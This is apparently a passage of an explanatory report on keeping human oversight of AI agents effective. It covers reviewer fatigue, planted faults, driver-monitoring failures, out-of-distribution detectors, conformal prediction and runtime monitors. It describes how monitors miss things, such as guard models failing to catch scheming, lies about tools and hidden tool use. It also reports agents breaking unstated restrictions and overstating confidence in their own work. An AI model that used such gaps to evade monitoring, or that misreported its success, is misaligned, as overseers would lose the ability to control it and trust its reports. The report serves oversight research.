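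The manual spell worked both when everyone received it and when only people with poor detection did. A fixed schedule is simpler, and operators can prepare for it. Handovers triggered by software may come when the operator is already busy, and the operator may lose track of who is in control. Scheduled handovers suit only work that a person can do safely at that moment. A robotaxi company should not hand a moving car to a remote agent for practice, but it could send the agent questions that the car's software has already resolved correctly and compare the answers.

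Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to give the reviewer of an AI agent's work a more active role. The reviewer can record a decision before seeing the agent's, which prevents the agent's answer from becoming the starting point for their own. The software can prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind an approval, or offer several options for a consequential step instead of one to accept or reject. It can also let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. This is only safe if the agent can't do anything irreversible before the review.

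Reviewers take longer when they work out their own answer before seeing the agent's. Suppose checking an agent's answer takes two minutes and solving the case from scratch takes eight. Checking 100 answers would take 200 minutes, and solving every case first would add 800. Solving a random ten first would add only 80 minutes and would still show how often the reviewer and the agent disagree when neither has influenced the other. Reviewers should not know in advance which ten they will get, or they may be careful only with those.

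Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an action should not benefit from its approval. A small team cannot give every developer a second reviewer, but it can require one for changes to live data. Managers can also drop targets for the number of tasks completed, since stopping to check makes them harder to meet.

### Length of watch, breaks and rotation

Shorter watches help most when signals appear briefly and vanish, as they did for the radar observers. Since most of the decline in such tasks occurs in the first half hour, 30 minutes is a reasonable first limit for someone watching a scrolling log or live video. The manager can adjust it using the operator's record of hits and false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long-running supervision among several people. They do not say how long a watch should last, and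 they did not test any schedule.

Changing operators frequently takes extra staff time, because each new operator has to build a picture of the situation, as Bainbridge's process operators did before their shifts. If two people alternate every half hour and overlap for five minutes at each change, one hour of coverage takes 70 minutes of work. The incoming operator can use the overlap to ask what has changed and what the system is about to do. A complicated process may need a much longer overlap, and longer watches may then be the better compromise.

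What operators do between watches also matters, because moving from one quiet screen to another gives them nothing active to do. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task, which also maintains skill.

A reviewer who has stopped reading commands because the agent is nearly always right may approve them just as quickly after a break. Approval prompts stay on the screen until answered, so limiting the number of reviews per person probably makes more sense than limiting review time, though nobody has established a safe number.

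### Manual practice

Mitchell and colleagues want operators to do the underlying task regularly without AI, so that each person keeps their skill and the organization always has someone who understands the work well enough to oversee it. Their inventory has no measurements of how much practice is enough. The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues indirectly supports regular practice, since programming skill helped people catch silent defects but experience with agents did not detectably help. Working with an agent may therefore be a poor substitute for programming, although the skilled programmers may have differed in other ways.

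Besides practicing the whole task, operators need to practice taking over partway through, because they usually step in when a task is half done and already going wrong. A pilot who flies an ordinary landing by hand maintains handling skills but does not practice working out why the autopilot has disconnected. A useful exercise for a developer would start with a copy of a database that an agent has partly moved to a new format, with one step done wrongly. The developer would have to stop the agent, find out which records it had changed and restore them. The exercise would also test the stop button and the backups.

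A day of practice without the agent can reduce output less than it seems to. Suppose a developer produces one unit of work a day unaided and three with an agent. Over 20 working days, the developer produces 60 units with the agent every day and 58 if one day is unaided, a loss of 3.3 percent. Managers who compare weekly output will still see a drop in the week of the practice, so they should schedule it themselves rather than leave developers to fit it in.

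Mitchell and colleagues also suggest training people to recognize when their attention is flagging. This may be worth doing, but operators should not be the only judges of when they need a break. In a Macquarie University study, people using automated driving overestimated their situation awareness and readiness to respond, and they were slower to recognize hazards than people who were driving actively (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*).

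### Seeded events

Airport security has long used threat image projection to show screeners more threats than passengers actually carry. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. Screeners also learn about misses that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Signal detection theory explains why planting faults could raise detection. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them faulty, and the reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and considers a miss as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer's best criterion for stopping an action is so strict that the chance of catching the fault is below 1 percent. If the software plants 110 more faults that the reviewer cannot tell from real ones, 10 percent of all actions are faulty. The best criterion becomes much looser, and the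 chance of catching the real fault rises to 46 percent. But the reviewer must check 11 percent more actions and will wrongly stop about 18 good ones. People usually adjust their criterion less than the theory prescribes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

The benefit also depends on planted faults resembling real ones. If every planted command deletes an entire database, reviewers can learn to look only for that. Obvious faults test only whether the reviewer is reading. Reviewers stay practiced at finding silent defects, such as a refund the code ignores, only if finding the planted faults requires the same kind of test.

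It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people searching for rare ones. In the flight simulation, monitoring stayed better for the remaining blocks after ten minutes of manual work. But in the coding study, the extra care people took after a visible failure may have disappeared after a single correct task. These results favor planting faults throughout the work over holding an occasional training day, and a team should check whether detection drops when it stops planting them.

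Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for AI agents under the name "canaries". They suggest inserting known errors into the agent's output. A reviewer who misses one can then take a break, change tasks or be retrained. A single miss is weak evidence of a problem, since even a reviewer who catches 80 percent of faults will miss one in five. Canaries can also test the agent. For example, someone can delete a file, ask the agent to summarize it, and check that it reports the file missing instead of inventing a summary. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial, so it is not yet known how much canaries would improve the review of real agent work.

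A planted error must never cause the harm it imitates. The software that shows a planted command to the reviewer must be unable to run it, even if the reviewer approves it. If the error is in a document or code, the system must record it and remove it before the work goes to a customer. Removing it is harder than with X-ray images, because later steps of the agent's work may build on the error. The safest method is to plant the error in a copy that the agent does not use.

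Planted events can also affect trust. In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport reported what looked like a bomb on the X-ray screen. It was a test image, but the software failed to display the message identifying it as one, and officials evacuated the security area for about two hours. Mistaking a real fault for a test would be worse, because the operator might report it without urgency. Operators should therefore respond to every fault as if it were real, and the software should identify a planted one as soon as they respond.

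The planted faults could also make a reliable agent look unreliable. In the example above, the reviewer sees faults in 10 percent of the actions, although the agent itself made only one error per 1,000 actions. Labeling the planted faults afterward lets the reviewer learn the agent's true error rate. Reviewers' trust in their employer depends on how it responds when they miss a fault. They have less reason to resent the planting if they know about it in advance and receive help after a miss than if they first learn of it when they are disciplined.

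### Monitoring the operator's attention

Seeded events show what an operator catches, but they are unsuitable for highway driving, where planting a stopped car would be unsafe. Carmakers instead use cameras to monitor the driver's face. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which this monitoring did not keep the driver's attention on the road. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver is still responsible for watching the road.

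On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford driver had been looking at the car's infotainment system. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both of their drivers. The Ford driver was impaired by substance use and had probably been using a cell phone. The NTSB attributed both Ford drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation. In each case, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments before. Neither the Ford drivers nor the automated systems braked or steered before impact.

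Ford's system issued a distraction alert when the driver looked away for too long, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer. Suppose the limit is five seconds, and a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for four seconds and then at the road for half a second. The timer never runs out, although the driver is looking away for almost 27 of every 30 seconds. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car travels about 134 meters during each look at the screen. The NTSB concluded that monitoring systems need to evaluate the pattern of glances over a longer period. A monitor that added up the time spent looking away would detect this driver's distraction within seconds.

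The Philadelphia crash showed that the camera system also did not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at an object in front of it, so a driver could hold a phone in the line of sight without causing an alert. Even a camera that recognized the phone could not detect whether a driver looking at the road had noticed what was there.

NTSB said the US urgently needs performance requirements for driver monitoring, and pointed to stricter tests that the European New Car Assessment Programme and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already use. It also criticized the design for letting drivers turn off automatic emergency braking and for not requiring the speed assistance system to be on during partial automation. If the Philadelphia car had been traveling at 45 mph, its collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less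 severe. NTSB addressed new recommendations to Ford, the Department of Transportation and the road safety regulator. Better monitoring might not have saved the people in Philadelphia, because an impaired driver can respond badly even to a timely alert, which is one reason to limit speed as well.

For people who review text, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking behavior instead of gaze. Warning signs include review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that fail to rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. The employer can also track how often reviewers disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, such as a reviewer working faster after learning the codebase or disagreeing less because the agent has improved. Combining these signs with seeded events helps tell the difference,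 because a fast reviewer who still catches the planted faults does not need correcting.

Such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, a developer who must spend at least 30 seconds on each approval can leave the prompt open and read email. Employers will get more accurate data if they use it only to adjust the work and agree with operators beforehand on who can see it.

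### Two answers to approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents mostly do so by answering approval prompts, which causes fatigue. One of the two main proposals for addressing this fatigue comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who want developers and employers to redesign the agent and the workplace around the human overseer. They recommend combining friction at important decisions with training, breaks, separate roles and monitoring of how well the oversight works. Several of these measures, such as breaks and planted errors, can still help when the operator's judgment has deteriorated, because they don't depend on that judgment at the time.

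They also worry about a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that discourage questions. This is plausible, but they have not observed it in a deployed agent. Developers could watch for it by comparing users' approvals with careful reviews of a random sample of the same work.

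The other proposal is to have software check routine actions and people review only plans and high-stakes changes. Anthropic's results support this division, since its automated check outperformed the testers on dangerous commands, and users seem to engage more with plans than with permission prompts. However, people then see less of what the agent does between the plan and the result. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are routine, and if they misclassify a destructive command, it may run without a person seeing it.

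The proposals overlap more than their advocates' emphasis suggests. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for properties that need no judgment, limits on what an agent may do without approval, and review in batches. But they argue that better tools are not enough, because explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and no interface can fix a session that is too long or a reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge. This is a good argument against relying on explanations alone, but it applies less to checks that block dangerous commands automatically, since those work whether or not the reviewer is tired.

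Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. They support this partly with users' reports of lost concentration and evidence of reduced brain connectivity during essay writing with a language model, but neither measures how well people oversee agents. The coding study is more relevant. It found that experience with agents made no detectable difference, which gives little reason to expect people to adapt without help.

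Mitchell and colleagues reject a further objection, that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning AI systems with what people want. They reply that this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that some failures will remain because a flexible agent serves people whose needs conflict. For example, an agent that does exactly what one employee asks can still harm a customer. Better alignment would also make errors rarer, and therefore harder for a reviewer to catch.

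They concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A developer who has to explain every approval will look for a way to turn the question off, so it is better to ask only before serious or irreversible actions. An employer can let software handle the other approvals, but should not expect this to free enough time for better oversight. Removing 50 ten-second prompts a day saves a developer about eight minutes. Practice, a second review and a proper examination of a plan all take longer, so the employer needs to set aside separate time for them.

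## Detecting situations the AI system was not trained to handle

Software that handles routine approvals has to recognize the cases that are not routine, because operators often fail to notice them. In 2022 the National Academies listed as an open research question whether an AI system could track its own limitations well enough to call in a person when needed. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data the system learned from. Current detectors can catch many of these inputs when they look very different from that data, but miss most of those that look similar to it.

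### Setting up a detector

The first step is to write down the conditions the system is meant for. Suppose a hospital uses a program that sorts chest X-rays into "normal", "pneumonia" and "collapsed lung". Its conditions are adult patients, images taken from the front, and two models of X-ray machine, because those are what its developers trained it on.

The hospital then chooses signals that show when a case falls outside them. Simple rules can check some conditions without machine learning. For example, the image file records the patient's age and the machine model, so the program can refuse a child's scan. Rules only catch problems that somebody anticipated. A learned detector is meant to catch the rest, such as an implant that no patient in the training data had. It gives each input a score, which should be higher for less familiar inputs.

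Next comes the threshold. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes a common method, which ranks the new score against the scores of n normal cases that the developers set aside. The result is a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of normal cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The program raises an alert if p is no larger than the false-alarm rate the hospital will accept. If 4 of 999 normal scans score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000 (counting the new scan), or 0.5 percent, which triggers an alert at a limit of 1 percent. This rule keeps false alarms within the limit on average, provided that future normal cases resemble the ones set aside. It does not control the hit rate, which depends on new kinds of cases that nobody has seen yet.

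Finally, the hospital decides what the program does while it waits for a person. It can leave the scan in the radiologist's ordinary queue, where it would have gone anyway. A coding agent can continue with the parts of a task that do not depend on the answer. A moving car needs a maneuver it can complete without help. False alarms do more harm when waiting is more harmful, so the threshold should take the harm of waiting into account.

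### Output confidence and energy scores

The simplest detectors use the classifier's own output. For each class c, a classifier computes a number f_c called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_k), summing over all classes k.

A detector based on confidence treats an input as unfamiliar if the largest of these probabilities is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call this the most common approach of its type and find it still highly competitive. The energy score, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) sets out, uses the same logits differently:

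E = −T log Σ exp(f_c / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature, usually 1. Familiar inputs should have lower energy.

Suppose one scan produces the logits 8, 2 and 1, and another produces 1, −5 and −6. The gaps between the logits are the same, so softmax gives the top diagnosis 99.7 percent both times. The energies are −8.0 and −1.0, so only the energy score marks the second scan as less familiar.

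Energy is not necessarily the better detector in practice. *TriScore* (2026) compares detectors on photographs of things outside the classifier's training classes. The table shows its results converted to hit rates at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The images in the NINCO and SSB-Hard collections resemble the training classes, while those in iNaturalist differ more.

| Detector | NINCO | SSB-Hard | iNaturalist |
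|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 39% | 19% | 63% |
| Energy | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| TriScore (combines energy with two other signals) | 43% | 17% | 70% |
| GEN (uses the spread of all the class probabilities) | 52% | 21% | 79% |

Even GEN missed nearly four in five of the SSB-Hard images. In a hospital, a detector like this would probably catch a photograph of a foot more often than an image of a lung disease that resembles pneumonia.

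### Distance from the training data

Other detectors look inside the model. Before a neural network computes its logits, it represents the input as a long list of numbers called features. To measure how unusual those features are, developers run the training data through the network and calculate the average features μ_c for each class. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new input with features h, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

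D² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The minimum means that only the distance to the nearest class counts.

The covariance matrix lets this detector catch some unusual combinations of values. For example, if two features usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, an input two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. An input two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of 8.9, although each value is unremarkable by itself. The method assumes that the training data form a roughly elliptical cloud. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on systems that learn to act by trial and error, lists this assumption and errors in the estimated covariance as the method's main limitations.

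### Disagreement among models

Developers can also train several models on the same task and check whether they agree. On familiar inputs they should, because the training data taught them all the same answer. Elsewhere, each may have learned something different. Li and colleagues give the standard way of separating disagreement from ordinary doubt:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

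Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If four models all give "cat" and "dog" 50 percent each for an image, their average prediction has an entropy of one bit, but so does each model's own prediction, so disagreement is zero. If two models are certain of "cat" and two are certain of "dog", the average prediction is the same, but all of its entropy comes from disagreement. The image may be blurry in the first case, while in the second it may show something the training data did not cover.

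Li and colleagues object that models disagree less as training data grow, even on inputs the data never covered. In their test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made a detector based on disagreement worse, until it did little better than a single model. Models can therefore agree because they all make the same mistake.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the output of almost any model a guaranteed error rate by replacing a single answer with a set of answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains how. Developers take n cases with known answers that the model did not train on, called calibration cases. They give each a score s, such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If α is the error rate they will tolerate, the cutoff q is the score at position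 (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when they sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a new input x, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}, which guarantees P(correct answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration scans and a tolerated error rate of 10 percent, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20 percent. A scan rated 95 percent pneumonia gets one diagnosis. A scan rated 55 percent pneumonia, 30 percent collapsed lung and 15 percent normal gets two, and the hospital can send it to a radiologist.

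The guarantee holds on average over all patients, so the sets can still be wrong much more often for a small group. It also requires exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as the data being equally probable in any order. This means nobody could tell from the data which scans came from calibration and which came later, so the assumption fails when later cases are novel. If the patient has a disease that is not among the program's three diagnoses, no set can contain the right answer.

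*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tested five models trained to recognize chronic kidney disease from patient records at a hospital in India. Each model produced sets of possible answers that were meant to contain the correct one 90 percent of the time. The sets contained the correct answer for 80 to 98 percent of other patients from that hospital, but for only 21 to 25 percent of 97 patients in Boston. The test was harsh because the Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 measurements, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India.

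The size of the sets was not a reliable sign of the problem. One model returned a set with a single answer for 99 percent of the Boston patients, so a rule that sent only the other cases to a doctor would have sent almost none. Another model returned an empty set for about half of these patients, meaning that no answer fitted well enough. Cases with an empty set should therefore always go to a person.

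*SteelAgent* (2026) found something similar when predicting the strength of steel. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time did so only 37.6 percent of the time for steel from a data source the model had not been trained on. The average width of the intervals ranged only from 357 to 412 megapascals across the tests, so unreliable intervals looked about as precise as reliable ones. An operator can track how many real measurements fall inside the intervals and investigate a drop, though this check is more useful where measurements arrive within days than where they take years.

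### Whether agents ask for help

Language-model agents also need other methods, because they have no short list of classes and almost every task they receive is new in some way. The problem is often that the request leaves out information the agent needs, and the obvious remedy is to ask for it.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Four models solved 67 to 91 percent of the tasks within three attempts when they were given all the information, but 1 to 39 percent when they had to ask for some of it.

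That drop is partly by design, since the researchers kept only tasks that were almost impossible to pass without asking. The questions themselves are more informative. On programming tasks, the agents asked about only 24 to 36 percent of the gaps. The best result on database tasks was 61 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6, and just over half of its questions there were relevant. Trinh and colleagues combine the two measures as

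Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of questions that were relevant and recall is the share of gaps that a question resolved. An agent that finds 80 percent of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8 percent of them relevant, scores under 15 percent.

Asking everything at the start doesn't work either. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not explore the database, it found 11 percent of the gaps, because most only became apparent during the work. Operators should therefore expect useful questions partway through a task and be available to answer them. Newer models may ask better questions. Training can also help. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for good questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a similar gain for a trained model that matched GPT-5's success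 rate with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

Agents are especially poor at asking about restrictions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). When information was unclear or missing, agents asked for clarification in 9 to 11 percent of runs in three of the harnesses and 27 percent in the fourth. When the request left out a restriction, such as a ban on reading certain files, agents finished 78 percent of the tasks but broke the restriction in 95 percent of runs.

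An agent can hardly obey a restriction it has not been given, but it can ask what it is allowed to do. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering every question the agents asked would have raised their success rate from 0 to only 3 percent when a restriction was missing, compared with 13 to 37 percent when the goal was missing. Operators can sometimes rely on an agent to ask about an unclear goal, but they should state restrictions in advance and enforce the important ones through permissions.

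### Self-reported uncertainty

An operator can also ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each task, a second agent running the same model reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
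|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were too high, and an operator could not fix them by subtracting a fixed amount, because they also barely separated good work from bad. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the reviewer gave the correct one the higher estimate only 51 to 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Drops in confidence during the work were no more useful, since confidence usually fell by about the same amount whether the agent later succeeded or failed.

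Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an incorrect one-line fix an 85 percent chance of being right. A reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still discard the result, and gave the fix a 25 percent chance. Across all the models, the instruction reduced the share of failed solutions rated at least 70 percent likely to be correct from 72 to 45 percent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so it did not help tell them apart.

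Agreement between models was not a sign that their predictions were right. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence in a data analysis was least informative when the data contained no real pattern, which is when an analyst most needs a warning.

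An AI system's reports of its own confidence can still help decide which cases go to a person if someone first checks those reports against known outcomes, as Chatrath and colleagues did with hospital records. Without that check, a report of 90 percent confidence should not exempt an agent from review.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate automated check that monitors an AI system while it runs, so it does not depend on the system detecting its own problems. A recent example is Claude Code's automated check, which caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Anthropic's earlier post explains how this check works.

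Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. For any other action, a language model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it examines it again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to allow something dangerous. The written conditions from the start of the procedure are a list of trusted places, which by default includes only the current code repository. Users can add others.

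The second look reduced false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also raised the miss rate for real dangerous actions from 6.6 percent to the 17 percent mentioned earlier. That test included so few actions that the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In its August post, Anthropic reports that later changes cut the miss rate from 12 to 7 percent on a set of artificial attacks. Most of the changes gave the check more facts, such as whether a repository is public. The company cautions that 7 percent is not the miss rate in real use.

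When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and hand over to the user. If no user is present, the session ends. A single false alarm therefore usually causes one retry and does not interrupt anybody.

A monitor can itself meet something it was not trained for. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models, which are classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe, on a deliberately narrow set of examples. They then tested them on seven kinds of failure that the training set left out. They also added two detectors. One was the Mahalanobis distance. The other was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

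perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words)],

where N is the number of words or word fragments wᵢ. They added the detectors' combined score to the guard's, giving it as much weight as possible without making the guard worse at catching familiar failures. The table shows hit rates at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Failure | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
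| Tricking the model into breaking its rules | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 45.7% |

These were small models with restricted training, so the rates do not describe commercial monitors. Still, the detectors barely helped detect failures involving tools and code, which is worrying for anyone who supervises agents. Perplexity averages surprise over the whole conversation, which can hide a short lie. If 190 words have an average surprise of 2 and ten have a surprise of 6, the average rises only to 2.2. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than one, averaging 37.1 percent over the same eight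 rows, because the models' verdicts were so similar.

### When unfamiliar cases are rare

A detector with a good hit rate can still produce almost nothing but false alarms. If p is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are right = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

Suppose one case in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 percent of such cases. The table shows the expected results for a million cases, of which 100 are unfamiliar.

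| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.0855% | 95 | 855 | 1 in 10 |

For one alert in ten to be right, the false alarm rate must fall to about 0.09 percent. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers the hit rate. A detector with 95 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms has a sensitivity (d′) of 3.3. If its scores follow normal curves, raising the threshold until one alert in ten is right would cut its hit rate to just under half. Keeping the hit rate at 95 percent would require a much better detector, with a d′ of about 4.8.

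Such a low false-alarm rate is also hard to verify. With the ranking method, a limit of 0.09 percent requires at least 1,111 normal cases, and with that few, the detector alerts only if the new case scores higher than all of them. One mislabeled case in the set could disable the detector.

A planner can make alerts more useful by running the detector only where unfamiliar cases are more common or matter more. For example, the original detector, with its 5 percent false alarm rate, could run only on commands that change live data. If one in 100 of those commands were unfamiliar, about one in six alerts would be correct. The detector would miss unfamiliar cases elsewhere, which may be acceptable if their effects are easy to undo.

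How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each alert. Claude Code's check catches 83 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of safe ones. If one agent action in 10,000 were dangerous, about one in 49 blocks would be correct. That is tolerable when a false alarm only makes the agent retry, but a person who had to examine every block might soon stop taking them seriously.

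### Why detectors fail

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers have a basic flaw. These detectors measure whether an input has unusual features, or whether the classifier is unsure which known class it belongs to. But an unfamiliar input can have typical features and still be confidently assigned to a known class.

A model can fail to distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Features that separate cats from vehicles also fit dogs, so training did not require the network to tell the two animals apart. In comparisons between a dog image and a familiar one, the Mahalanobis distance scored the dog as less familiar only 54 percent of the time.

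Classifiers also make confident errors. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, detectors based on confidence or similar scores missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Such detectors can also flag familiar images by mistake, because a classifier may be unsure which object to name in a photograph that shows several.

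An agent's actions may each be routine but form a new combination. Reading a file that contains a password is routine, and so is posting text to a website, but doing one after the other could leak the password. A detector that scores each action separately would miss this. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes a detector that analyzes a stretch of behavior, but its success depends on the length of the stretch and the features chosen. A detector that covers only the last ten actions will miss a password that the agent read 50 actions earlier.

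Developers may also tune a detector on unfamiliar inputs that differ from the ones it will meet in use. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, testing a hospital's detector with photographs of feet may show little about how the detector handles a rare lung disease.

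Published results can be misleading for a related reason. The standard test for detecting unfamiliar objects takes familiar and unfamiliar images from different collections, so a detector can score well by recognizing which collection an image came from. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing* cites an analysis in which the advantage of one well-known method largely disappeared when both kinds of object came from the same collection. A planner should therefore test with novelties that differ from normal cases only in the ways that matter.

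Larger models trained on more data do better, but improve slowly on the hardest cases. Training a model to be unsure about examples of unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate on inputs it should handle. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on images with harmless changes such as added noise. Li and colleagues conclude that the usual detectors are the wrong tool for finding new classes. That seems too strong as practical advice, since Feng and colleagues' detectors caught some failures that the guard missed. An alert from such a detector is a reason to check the case, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that the case is familiar.

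### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong actions

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a detector of errors, because either can occur without the other.

| | The system acts correctly | The system acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The X-ray program recognizes a typical pneumonia | A coding agent writes an ordinary billing function that ignores refunds |
| Unfamiliar input | The program reads a scan from a new machine correctly | The program labels an implant it has never seen as pneumonia |

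Feng and colleagues measured how often harmless novelty causes alarms by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, but 98.4 percent with the Mahalanobis distance added. After the researchers added 20 of the Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the figure fell to 7.6 percent, and the detector caught as many real failures as before. Operators can therefore reduce this kind of false alarm quickly if somebody reviews the flagged cases and adds the harmless ones to the reference data. The reviewer has to be careful, because a harmful case added by mistake will look familiar to the detector from then on.

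*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight prediction tasks from one supply chain before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests found that the data had changed in all eight. But the share of conformal prediction sets that contained the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 points in another, and the size of the measured change in the data did not predict which tasks would have large drops.

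A better predictor was how heavily the model relied on a single input. Models that relied mostly on one input tended to fail badly when it changed, as happens with a transaction number, which never repeats. The link was strong, but Lee found it mainly in one family of models, and performance did not suffer on one task where the model relied heavily on a single input. Before deployment, a planner can still ask which input matters most to the model and whether it is likely to change.

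Operators need a check for wrong actions as well as one for unfamiliar inputs, and the alerts should look different because they call for different decisions. A radiologist who sees "This scan comes from an unknown machine" has to decide whether to trust the program's answer at all. A developer who sees "This command would delete 40,000 records" has to decide whether the user wanted that, even if the command is routine.

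### Learning to defer

The methods so far flag a case because it is unusual or dangerous. In learning to defer, a model instead passes on the cases that a person should decide. A simple version calculates a confidence score r(x) for each case and defers the case if

r(x) < τ.

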